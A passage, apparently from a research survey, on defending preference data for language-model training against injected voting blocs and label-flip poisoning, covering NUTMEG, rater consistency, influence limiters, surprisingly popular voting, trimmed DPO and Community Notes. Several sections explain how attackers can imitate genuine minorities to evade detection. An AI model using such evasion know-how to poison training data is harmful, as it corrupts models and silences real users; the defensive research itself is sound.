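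Small groups are much harder to represent. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group with 30% of the raters, but a group with 10% needed more than 15 labels per item to match that. Much of the difference comes from items that nobody in the group has labelled. With five randomly chosen raters per item, 59% of the items have no rater from a 10% group, and with 15 raters, 21% still have none. NUTMEG estimates the group's answer on these items from other items on which the remaining raters gave the same answer. Recruiting more people from the small group would help more than adding labels from everyone.

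On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgements of politeness better than models trained on majority or MACE labels, but there was no significant difference for judgements of offensiveness. The researchers also dropped every group that had supplied 5% or less of the labels, which excluded the smallest minorities from a method designed to protect minorities.

NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group has the same true answer, so it still treats people who dissent from their own group as spammers. It also needs to know which group each rater belongs to, and a leaderboard with anonymous voters lacks that information. Looking for varied answers doesn't solve this problem, because variety alone doesn't distinguish a minority's perspective from noise, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out in examining when language models can replace human raters.

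### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue for removing more raters. They argue that some apparent diversity comes from raters who have no opinion, and that an operator who keeps every unusual answer will keep a good deal of noise. They draw on Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

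One remedy is to compare each rater's answers with their other answers instead of with the majority's. An operator can repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or check whether a rater's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested raters' consistency in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and one rater gave 100 to one wording of a dangerous request and 0 to the other. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so this filter would probably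 not remove one social group much more than another.

Removing the less consistent half of the raters would change the balance of opinion, because the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. That figure is the difference between the two halves, though the paper's abstract presents 13 points as the effect of filtering. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, filtering would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

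Consistent raters may be stricter because they think harder about harm, or their strictness may make them consistent, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to contradict themselves. In that case, the filter would favour people who use the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models, so the changed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters but not which verdicts are right.

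A strict filter would also remove people with weak but real preferences. Suppose someone prefers A 75% of the time, depending on what they notice. The probability that they give the same answer twice is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, compared with 50% for a random clicker. Separating those rates by two standard deviations takes about 64 repeated pairs, and few raters would see that many. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such weak preferences can be useful for training.

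Agreement with others and consistency with oneself are separate properties, as the table shows for several kinds of rater.

| Rater | Agrees with the consensus? | Consistent with themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a majority taste | Yes | Yes |
| Careful, with a minority taste | No | Yes |
| Clicks at random | No | No |
| Gives every item the most common rating | Often | Yes |
| Always clicks the left-hand answer | About half the time | Not when the sides are swapped |
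| Votes for one company's model and otherwise follows the public ranking | Usually | Yes |

The main advantage of checking raters for self-consistency instead of consensus is that it doesn't remove careful dissenters. But it also fails to remove attackers, whose paid votes are as stable as sincere ones. A program that follows a fixed rule would be more consistent than almost any person, so giving more weight to consistent raters would increase the influence of an attacker who used such a program.

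### When the operator keeps every vote

Keeping every rater doesn't protect a minority if the system fits one set of scores to everyone. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two people who compare coffees served at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other hot. The system records their choices without noting who made them and fits a single model to them all. The model learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes.

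A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose 60 people like hot coffee best and 40 like iced, and each of them compares every pair of five drinks:

| Drink | Rank among 60 hot-coffee drinkers | Rank among 40 iced-coffee drinkers | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 2nd | 2nd | 300 |
| Hot | 1st | 4th | 280 |
| Iced | 4th | 1st | 220 |
| Scalding | 3rd | 5th | 120 |
| Frozen | 5th | 3rd | 80 |

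The Bradley–Terry model ranks these drinks by total wins, as the Borda count would, so lukewarm coffee comes first although it is nobody's favourite. All 1,000 votes are honest, and the operator has kept them all. Removing the 40 iced-coffee drinkers would put hot coffee first, which is ideal for the majority and the fourth choice of everyone else. Lukewarm coffee may be a fair compromise if everybody must have the same drink, but a chatbot can give different people different answers.

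Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a small language model. They simulated one rater who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones, then trained the model on a mixture of their choices. It wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models of either rater's taste did. When they simulated a single rater who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. In the coffee example, they separated the two people's tastes without knowing who had made each choice, but the same technique failed with the language model.

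Pooling labels also hides how much raters disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes how training on pooled labels rewards a language model equally for a decisive answer whether raters agreed or were split.

Comparing a model with the whole rater pool may not reveal that it fits some groups poorly. *AltRA-Test* compared language models' safety ratings with those of the DICES raters. Four models were acceptable substitutes for raters drawn from the whole pool, but only one was acceptable in all 13 demographic groups. Two of the other three failed only among Latine raters. All the failures were narrow, so they are stronger evidence that averages can hide a poor fit than that these models serve Latine users badly.

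A system could instead keep each person's votes separate and learn to predict that person's answers. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models built to do this still predicted a person's answers better the more that person agreed with other raters. The number of labels a person had supplied was not significantly related to how well the models predicted their answers. These are correlations, but they suggest that collecting more votes from the same dissenters may not be enough to make a model represent them as well as the majority.

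## Can an injected bloc be told apart from a genuine minority at all?

Methods that protect minority raters also protect any fake account that votes like one. If an attacker imitates a minority well and the operator has only the votes, better statistics can't tell the two apart. The operator needs other information, and each kind depends on assumptions that an attacker can try to satisfy.

### Two platforms with the same votes

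Imagine two platforms with 1,000 accounts each. On both, 900 accounts belong to people who prefer product A to product B. On the first platform, the other 100 accounts belong to people who sincerely prefer B. On the second, the seller of B runs those 100 accounts and makes them vote as such people would, on B and on everything else. The claim that nobody can tell these platforms apart has three premises:

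1. The seller can imitate sincere fans of B accurately.
2. The seller knows enough about their views to do so.
3. The operator has no information except the votes.

If all three hold, any rule for handling the votes gives the same result on both platforms. Suppose a rule removes the 100 accounts with probability r. It makes a mistake with probability r on the first platform and 1 − r on the second. The two error rates add to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the new votes also look the same on both platforms.

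The votes have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the decision depends only on how common attacks are and how much harm each mistake does. An operator who believes nine in ten such blocs are sincere and both mistakes are equally bad should keep them all, which means an attacker who knows this will succeed every time.

The same problem arises when many computers train one model together and some of them are malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a "mimic" attack in which all the malicious computers copy the updates of one honest computer. No filter can single out the copies, but they give the copied computer's data too much weight. With 5 malicious computers out of 25 and different data on each honest one, plain averaging produced a model with 92.7% accuracy. The median and Krum, two of the defences that Wang and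 Zuccon tested on search rankings, produced models with 64.3% and 37.3%. All three methods stayed above 90% when the honest computers had similar data. The defences lowered accuracy because they discarded unusual honest updates and kept the copies.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that differences between honest participants can make it impossible to reach the best model exactly. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a similar limit from two training problems that have different best solutions but can produce the same result after robust averaging.

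### How good the imitation has to be

An injected bloc can evade detection even if it imitates a genuine minority imperfectly. Let d be the largest difference between the two platforms in the probability of any pattern of votes. The two error rates then add up to at least 1 − d, which is 0.9 when d is 0.1.

However, small errors in imitating sincere fans become visible across a whole bloc. Suppose sincere fans of B agree with the majority on 75% of other pairs, while the seller's accounts do so on 80%. Over 40 votes, one account's excess agreement is only 0.7 standard deviations. Over the bloc's 4,000 votes, it is 7.3. But to use this test, the operator must already know the 75% rate, which it would have to learn from people it knows to be real.

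If the operator doesn't know what real minorities like, the seller can invent a minority instead of studying one. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe fake raters who behave exactly like honest ones, except that the attacker has shuffled the items. They rate some arbitrary item as highly and as consistently as honest raters rate the best one. An invented taste may look odd to someone who knows the subject, for example if a group loves one horror film and dislikes every similar film.

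The seller also has to make the accounts differ from one another. On Community Notes, users of the social network X rate notes on posts. Jay Baxter says the system looks for people who have rated things very similarly and may treat them as one person. This would catch a hundred copies of the same record, but it could also count a close-knit community of real people as a single vote.

The third premise holds for a published dataset that does not record who made each judgement, but not for most working platforms, which can also use timing, devices and network addresses. Baxter also mentions verified phone numbers. These signals can separate the two platforms only if the seller cannot imitate them. If the seller can, the same argument applies to the record with these signals included.

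### Making raters earn their influence

An operator can limit the damage from a bloc without deciding whether it is genuine. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) does this with an algorithm called the influence limiter. Suppose a site predicts how much Ana will like a film and updates the prediction each time someone else rates it. When Ana rates the film herself, the site checks whether each person's rating had moved the prediction towards her rating or away from it. People gain credit for improving predictions and lose it for making them worse, and their credit limits how far they can move the next prediction.

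Each account starts with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of Sybil accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will accept. No account can do more harm than the good it has already done plus c/n, so n accounts together can do at most c in net damage. This holds whatever the share of honest raters. The scheme is also fairer to minorities than a consensus check, because people earn credit by predicting Ana's ratings. If Ana has unusual tastes, people who share them gain the most influence over her recommendations.

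The guarantee covers net damage across all items, so a single item can still be badly affected. A seller could rate a thousand films helpfully and use the credit to promote one bad film. Ana would lose little overall, but the rival film would still suffer. The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, not how it distorts the site's use of later ratings. Resnick and Sami leave that problem to future work.

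This protection also gives honest newcomers little influence at first, so some of their information is lost. The loss from each genuine rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and Resnick and Sami prove that any method with the same guarantee must sometimes discard about that much. Their proof uses attackers who guess. Among 1,000 accounts that guess yes or no at random, about one will get the first ten answers right, and among a million, about one will get the first 20 right. An operator who trusts a real expert after ten correct answers will also trust the lucky guesser, so the operator has to wait longer as the number of possible fake accounts grows. If that number had no limit, the operator would have to discard everything that genuine raters contribute.

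This delay probably hurts small communities most. If few people share Ana's tastes and each rates only five films, they may never gain enough credit to improve her recommendations.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) analyses users who choose whether to interact with something, such as a seller, and then learn how well it went. Honest users can do almost as well as if they had pooled their experience, even when most users are malicious. Adding malicious users or users with different tastes does them little damage. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on telling the two groups apart, although the analysis treats sincere differences in taste as another possible source of harm.

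### Finding good items when most raters are unreliable

Steinhardt and colleagues show that a manager can find good items even if only a small fraction α of the raters are reliable. Reliable raters rank items roughly as the manager would, with independent errors. The others may collude and may know everything about the reliable raters. Each rater rates a few random items, and the manager also rates a few.

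The manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items. With equal numbers of raters and items, the method finds a set of that size whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set, with 99% probability, if

ratings per person ≥ constant / (β · α³ · ε⁴)

ratings by the manager ≥ constant · log(1/(αβε)) / (β · ε²)

Neither requirement grows with the number of raters. The proof relies on reliable raters agreeing with one another and so forming one large cluster. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, which means at most ten when a tenth are reliable. Most pairs of raters have rated no items in common, so the algorithm finds the clusters from patterns in the whole table of ratings. The manager then compares each cluster with a few ratings of their own and keeps the best match.

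The formula is far from practical in hard cases. If α, β and ε are all 0.1 and both constants are 1, each rater has to supply 100 million ratings and the manager about 6,900. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number required from each rater is probably higher than necessary.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish sincere dissent from injection, because "reliable" means agreeing with the manager. Fans of B would form their own cluster, and the manager would reject it whether they were real or not. The method can identify honest raters when most raters are dishonest, but only if the manager shares the honest raters' standards.

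*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) presents methods that produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, instead of a single answer. If half of the data are real and the other half are a shifted copy, no method can tell which half is real, but a method can report an answer for each. About log(m) trusted data points are then enough to choose among m answers.

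Later work extends the result to crowdsourcing. In *A Data Prism* (2017), the number of trusted answers needed doesn't grow with the number of questions, even if few workers are reliable. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives guarantees for learning a simple classifier when most workers are adversarial. But according to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only rough answers, so the answer chosen with trusted data was rough too.

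For questions of taste, the list of candidate rankings may be more useful than the final choice. A ranking with A first and another with B first could both describe real groups of people. If the trusted data come only from the majority, using them to choose one ranking would eliminate the minority's.

### Why small groups lose the most

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) calculates how much harm undetectable corruption can do to groups of different sizes. It studies models that make yes-or-no decisions and measures unfairness as the difference between the fractions of two groups that receive a "yes". In its setting, an attacker can replace a randomly chosen fraction α of the training examples with anything, including false information about which group a person belongs to.

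Let P be the smaller group's share of the population. For some learning problems, any method has at least a 50% chance of producing a model whose unfairness exceeds that of the best available model by at least

α / (2 · P · (1 − P) · (1 − α))

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives this limit when the attacker corrupts 1% of the data.

| Smaller group's share | Extra gap between the groups |
|---|---|
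| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 percentage points |
| 2% | 26 percentage points |
| 1% | 51 percentage points |
| 0.5% | 100 percentage points |

The proof is a version of the two-platforms argument, with two populations that differ only in a few rare cases. The attacker adds an equal number of false cases that would be genuine in the other population, so the corrupted data look the same for both populations. One model is fairer and more accurate for the first population, and another is better for the second. Any method must therefore choose the wrong model at least half of the time for one of the populations, however much data it has. Small groups suffer more because the same number of false examples makes up a larger share of the data about them.

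This worst-case result assumes a specially constructed problem and an attacker who knows everything, and it concerns classification, not ranking. But Konstantinov and Lampert show that two natural learning methods come within a constant factor of the limit, so its growth for small groups is not just a weakness of the proof. They also construct cases in which the attacker makes the model unfair without reducing its accuracy, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy would not notice.

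### Information that can break the tie

The most direct test is a trusted audit, in which the operator asks a random sample of people it knows to be real whether they prefer B. If 10% of real users prefer B, a sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If no real users prefer B, the sample will contain none. A smaller minority needs a larger sample: for a group that makes up 1% of users, the same 99% chance requires 459 people.

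An audit estimates how many people prefer B without identifying which accounts are real. That may be enough, because the operator can use the estimate to set the weight given to B's supporters. But the sample must come from the right population, and inviting accounts at random could bring in the seller's accounts. The seller could also bribe people in the sample. Baxter describes a related check that compares random samples of raters with people who chose to rate something. A large difference may indicate an attack.

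Requiring a costly form of identity, such as a verified login, makes a bloc more expensive to create. At $5 an account, 100 accounts cost $500, which might deter someone promoting a blog post but not someone promoting a commercial model. The seller can also pay 100 real people, each with a valid phone number, to vote for B. The check proves that they are people but cannot establish whether their votes are sincere. It can also exclude genuine users who cannot get an accepted phone number or don't want to reveal one.

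NUTMEG relies on known group membership, which helps only if the membership data is true. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), which studies how to choose people by lottery for citizens' assemblies, assumes that coalitions can freely misreport their characteristics. A seller who can do the same will assign the fake accounts to whichever group is most useful. Verifying membership doesn't stop the seller from hiring people within the group.

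Later outcomes can help if the seller can't control them. The influence limiter uses Ana's own rating of a film as the outcome, and a shop could use returns or repeat purchases. But a person with different tastes may have a different outcome. If most buyers return B, that doesn't prove its fans were lying, so the operator needs outcomes from people like them. If the operator pools outcomes across a group, the seller can add fake accounts to the group that report enjoying B.

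### Asking what other people will answer

An operator can also ask people to predict one another's votes. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use these predictions to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. In their example, most people wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong.

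Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not, while 90% would if it were. People know these figures but not which case is true, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Only 60% do, so "no", the correct answer, is more popular than predicted, or "surprisingly popular". Across 490 questions, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

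Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and people's confidence in them are not always enough to find the right answer. They construct two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, and the predictions provide the information needed to tell them apart.

However, this rule separates an informed minority from a mistaken majority, not a sincere minority from a fake one. It assumes that the question has a best answer and that people respond honestly. Suppose everyone on the second platform, including the seller's accounts, predicts that 2% will choose B. The seller's votes raise the actual share to 10%, so the rule selects B. Injected votes are often surprisingly popular because honest people don't expect them.

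Prelec and colleagues discuss a different attack, in which someone submits a falsely low prediction for their favourite answer. They suggest discouraging it with a "truth serum", which rewards people for accurate predictions and for answers with a high value of

log(actual share / predicted share)

For B this is log(10/2), or about 1.6, so the seller's accounts would score well. The reward can discourage one person from lying, but a bloc can change its own reward by changing the actual share.

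The rule is also less reliable outside factual questions. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, found that it predicted 51.4% of American football results correctly, while majority voting predicted 53.9%. Among people who had done well on a football quiz, the rule did slightly better than majority voting, at 60.2% against 59.0%. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, adapted the rule to rankings and found that even a few predictions helped, but they too were trying to recover a true ranking.

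Peer prediction, a related family of methods, scores people by how much their answers help predict other people's. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), such a method gave low reliability scores to a group of sources that agreed with one another but made only generic statements, while majority voting rated that group most reliable. A bloc that imitates an informed minority is harder to catch, and some guarantees do not cover collusion, including the one in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026).

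### When real people coordinate sincere votes

Suppose the operator finds that all 100 accounts belong to real people who prefer B, but also learns that a fan club asked them to vote. These votes are injected feedback if the club aimed to steer the ranking. Whether the operator should discount them is a separate question that depends partly on what counts as manipulation.

One view is that manipulation means misreporting a preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misreport to pull a language model towards their own preferences. It shows that one such person among k can substantially distort the result, and that any method that removes the incentive to misreport must perform k times worse than the best policy. On this view the fan club is not manipulating the system, because its members report their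 real preferences. If the system is supposed to learn what people want, ignoring the club's members because they organised would discard true information. Organising may also be the only way for a small group to be noticed, which is why Chattopadhyay and colleagues present their attack on rankings partly as a tool for collective action.

The opposing view is that the value of a vote depends on its independence. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) cites Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision if its members judge independently and each is right more than half of the time. If 101 independent people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but only 60% of the time if 100 of them copy the other one. Prelec and colleagues found a related problem when art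 professionals estimated prices. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the right side of a $30,000 dividing line, but the majority chose it only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted that shared knowledge once per person.

This objection is strong when a question has a right answer, or when club members vote without looking at the products. It is weaker for questions of taste. If 100 people have tried both products and prefer B, they hold 100 real preferences, even if they all heard about the vote from the same email.

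Coordination can still make a ranking misleading by changing who votes. Suppose 10,000 of a site's 100,000 users prefer B. Normally 1% of users vote, but the fan club persuades 20% of B's supporters to do so. B gets 2,000 votes and A gets 900, so B appears to have 69% support when its real share is 10%, even though nobody has lied or voted twice. Removing the club's votes would hide most of the minority's support. An operator who wants to know what its users prefer should weight the votes to match B's real share, which it would have to learn from an audit.

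## Which methods limit the damage without deciding who is fake?

An operator who cannot tell a fake bloc from a real minority can still limit how much any set of votes can change the results. Fake-Aware Ranking limits the effect of clicks by widening its error margins, and the influence limiter limits the effect of accounts by making them earn credit. Similar methods for preference data put limits on comparisons, people, groups or spending. All these methods let some injected feedback through, and most also weaken some honest feedback.

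### Removing the comparisons that could do the most harm

In log-linear DPO, flipping a comparison shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, so a defender can calculate in advance how much harm each possible flip could do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build two defences on this. They give each pair of answers an impact score

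s = β · ‖ψ(A) − ψ(B)‖

where ψ(A) and ψ(B) are the features of the two answers and the bars denote the length of the difference. The score is the same whichever answer won, so the defender doesn't need to know which labels are false.

Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. Soft-Trim-K Robust-DPO keeps every pair but gives each of the top K a reduced weight:

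weight = e^(−(K + 1 − rank) / τ)

Rank 1 has the highest score, and τ controls how sharply the weights fall. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. These values gave the top pair 9% of an ordinary pair's weight, the 24,000th pair 30%, and pairs near the cut-off almost 100%.

Each defence introduces two errors, which Yang and colleagues bound separately. Removing honest pairs changes the gradient even if nobody has attacked, and any flips among the remaining pairs change it further. For Trim-K with N pairs,

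bias from trimming ≤ 4βK / N

surviving attack ≤ K · δ / (N − K)

where δ is the highest impact score left after trimming. With β = 0.1, K = 100 and N = 10,000, the first limit is 0.004. No score can exceed 2β, or 0.2, so the second limit is at most about 0.002, and the total error at most about 0.006.

These limits hold for any K flips, even if the attacker knows the defence, but they do not show that trimming helps. With no defence, 100 flips can shift the gradient by at most 100 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.002. A tighter bound based on the actual scores is also never lower than the matching limit for ordinary DPO. Trimming helps only if removing the pairs causes much less bias than the bound allows, which only an experiment can show.

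A small error in the gradient can also move the weights a long way if the loss is nearly flat. Yang and colleagues therefore test versions with a penalty for moving away from the reference weights. The penalty makes the loss steeper, but it also limits how much the model learns from honest raters.

### How trimming performed

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. In the attacked runs, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. The defender knew the true number of flips, so K was zero when there was no attack.

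| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs flipped | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
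| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. Against the targeted attack it did worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. The penalty alone cut the departure in that column from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it only to 0.118.

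Yang and colleagues tested trimming with the penalty against the targeted attack, using 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. It beat ordinary DPO, which has no defence, when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, but did worse than ordinary DPO at 5%. The experiments did not include backdoor attacks, which needed as little as 0.5% in the work described earlier.

### Whose comparisons have a high impact?

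The impact score depends on the answers being compared, not on who rated them. A majority vote and a minority vote on the same pair get the same score, so trimming, unlike a consensus check, does not single out dissenters.

However, the highest-scoring pairs are those whose answers differ most, and honest judgements on them are unusually informative. When Yang and colleagues ran Trim-K on clean data with K set to 48,000, it moved the model 0.018 away from the clean one. Among the versions with the penalty, removing random pairs from clean data did less harm than removing the same number of high-impact pairs.

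A group whose preferences show up mainly in such contrasts could lose its influence. Suppose 50 people want a chatbot to answer in their dialect, and they express this by voting on 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer in dialect and one in the standard language. If all 200 pairs have high impact scores, Trim-K removes them, and the model goes on answering as it did before. Yang and colleagues did not measure the effect on different groups of raters, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

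The result also depends on how the features represent an answer. In the main experiment, 35,256 pairs had an impact score of zero, so the model could learn nothing from them. The researchers cut each prompt and answer to a combined 256 tokens, so in many of these pairs a long prompt had probably left no room for the answers. Trim-K kept all of these pairs, so removing 30% of the dataset removed 38% of the pairs the model could learn from.

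### Losses designed for honest mistakes

Most earlier robust versions of DPO assume random errors or a change in the population of raters. If raters get 30% of labels wrong at random, the false labels cancel part of the signal and leave 70% − 30%, or 40%, of it. The noise-corrected loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, scales the signal back up:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) · loss(recorded label) − ε · loss(opposite label)) / (1 − 2ε)

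The assumed error rate, ε, can be any value below 50%. In the table, this loss did best against random flips and worst against the targeted attack. The correction amplifies false labels along with true ones. With ε at 0.3, each flip shifts the gradient of a log-linear model by β · Δψ / 0.4, 2.5 times as much as in ordinary DPO.

DR-DPO gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. Like other consensus checks, it would tend to discount minority judgements, although it reduces weights instead of removing raters. It failed badly against the targeted attack, possibly because a model that has learned from false labels assigns low probability to honest ones.

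KLDPO gives surprising labels more weight, while WDPO penalises sensitivity to small changes in the answers' features. Both are meant to produce models that still work for a population unlike the one in the training data. Both stayed about 0.1 away from the clean model in every test, including the one with no attack. They were the closest to the clean model under the targeted attack, but that comparison covers only one attack on one dataset.

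Mandal and colleagues (2024), in a paper on corruption-robust offline RLHF, assume from the start that an attacker can alter a fraction ε of the preference pairs in any way. Their method finds a range of plausible reward models and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Its guarantee weakens gradually as ε grows, with no single threshold at which it fails.

### How many malicious voters can a ranking tolerate?

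A method that fits a ranking to everyone's votes cannot reliably recover the true ranking once half of the voters are dishonest. If that half reverses the honest voters' preferences, the votes fit the true ranking and its reverse equally well.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) reaches that limit in theory, with algorithms that work as long as honest voters outnumber colluding ones. Malicious voters can disrupt Rank Centrality, a widely used method that scores items by a random walk from losers to winners, and the algorithms modify it to prevent this. They need more votes on each pair as the number of items grows, in proportion to its logarithm, whereas ordinary Rank Centrality can work with a fixed number.

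Agarwal and colleagues (2020) consider corrupted comparisons instead of corrupt voters. The Bradley–Terry model can help detect them because the score gap between A and B should equal the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B, for any third item C. If an attacker falsifies only the record of A against B, that record will be inconsistent with the gap calculated through every third item. If the attacker falsifies A's record against most other items, most of the calculated gaps will match the false record. The share of corrupted comparisons that a ranking can tolerate therefore depends on which pairs people have compared and which of those the attacker falsifies.

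Both studies assume that all honest voters share one set of scores. A sincere minority with a different ranking counts as corruption, and a method that tolerates 40% malicious voters can also ignore a minority of 40%.

### Using a median instead of an average

Someone who exaggerates a preference can move an average as far as they like. If five people score an answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the average is 3.8. If the last person reports 100 instead, the average rises to 22, but the median stays at 3.

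Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a "pessimistic median" for RLHF, which takes the median of people's scores and uses cautious estimates where there is little data. It only approximately removes the incentive to misreport, which avoids the large loss of performance that removing it completely would cause. If the data cover the relevant answers well enough, the resulting policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and samples grow.

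This guarantee applies to individuals who misreport, not to fake accounts. Suppose 100 honest people have scored an answer and 20 fake accounts add very high scores. The median moves from between the 50th and 51st honest scores to between the 60th and 61st. It stays within the range of honest scores as long as honest people outnumber the fake accounts, but moving ten places can change the median a lot when opinion is divided.

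A median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. If 51 people give an answer a score of 1 and 49 give it −10 because it insults them, the average is −4.4 but the median is 1.

### Keeping separate scores for separate groups

A system can also record disagreement instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each answer. Mixture models fit several sets of scores and estimate the share of people who hold each. Suppose 900 people score an answer at 1 and 100 accounts score it at 5. A single average would be 1.4, while a mixture model would show 90% of scores near 1 and 10% near 5. The 100 accounts do not distort the majority's score, whether or not they belong to real people.

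*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several, and that anonymous comparisons do not reveal the average score across types of people. If 60% of votes favour A over B, each person may choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always choose A and the rest always choose B. Two votes from the same person would help distinguish these cases, because they would match 52% of the time in the first and always in the second. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each comparison to another by the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

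They also give an example in which DPO picks the wrong winner. Two equally large groups score three answers. One group gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5. DPO ranks it above the first when the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives in the comparisons, but below the first when that share rises to 4%. Someone who could add answers to the pool might therefore change the outcome without casting a false vote, as in strategic nomination.

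If everyone must have the same model, the operator still needs a rule for combining the groups' scores. One candidate is max–min, which chooses the answer whose lowest score from any group is highest. Shirali and colleagues rule it out because comparisons reveal only differences in score. Suppose one group scores A at 3 and B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1. Max–min chooses B. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its votes, but max–min now chooses A. Averaging the groups' scores ranks A above B in both cases.

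Fake groups could also gain outsized influence under some of these rules. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are fake, they have 10% of the weight in an average over accounts, but a third if the system divides the accounts into three equally weighted groups and the fake accounts form one of them. Under max–min, a fake group of any size can determine the result by appearing to be the worst off. Shirali and colleagues describe another method that learns only from comparisons on which every type agrees, so one fake type could remove any comparison from training by disagreeing.

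Giving each group of users its own answers limits the damage, because fake accounts then affect only the users grouped with them. This protects a large majority better than a small minority. If 100 fake accounts imitate the tastes of 20 real people, they supply five sixths of the votes that determine what those 20 people see.

### Rewarding agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes, the system for adding context to posts on X, gives most credit to agreement between people who usually disagree. Users rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the main algorithm fits

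predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) · f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to give good ratings, i(user) is the rater's leniency, i(note) is the note's helpfulness, and f(user) and f(note) are the rater's and note's positions on a single axis of opinion. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions. If one camp rates a note highly and the other rejects it, the product of the positions accounts for much of the first camp's high ratings, and the note's helpfulness stays low. A bloc in one camp therefore has trouble getting a note published without support from the other.

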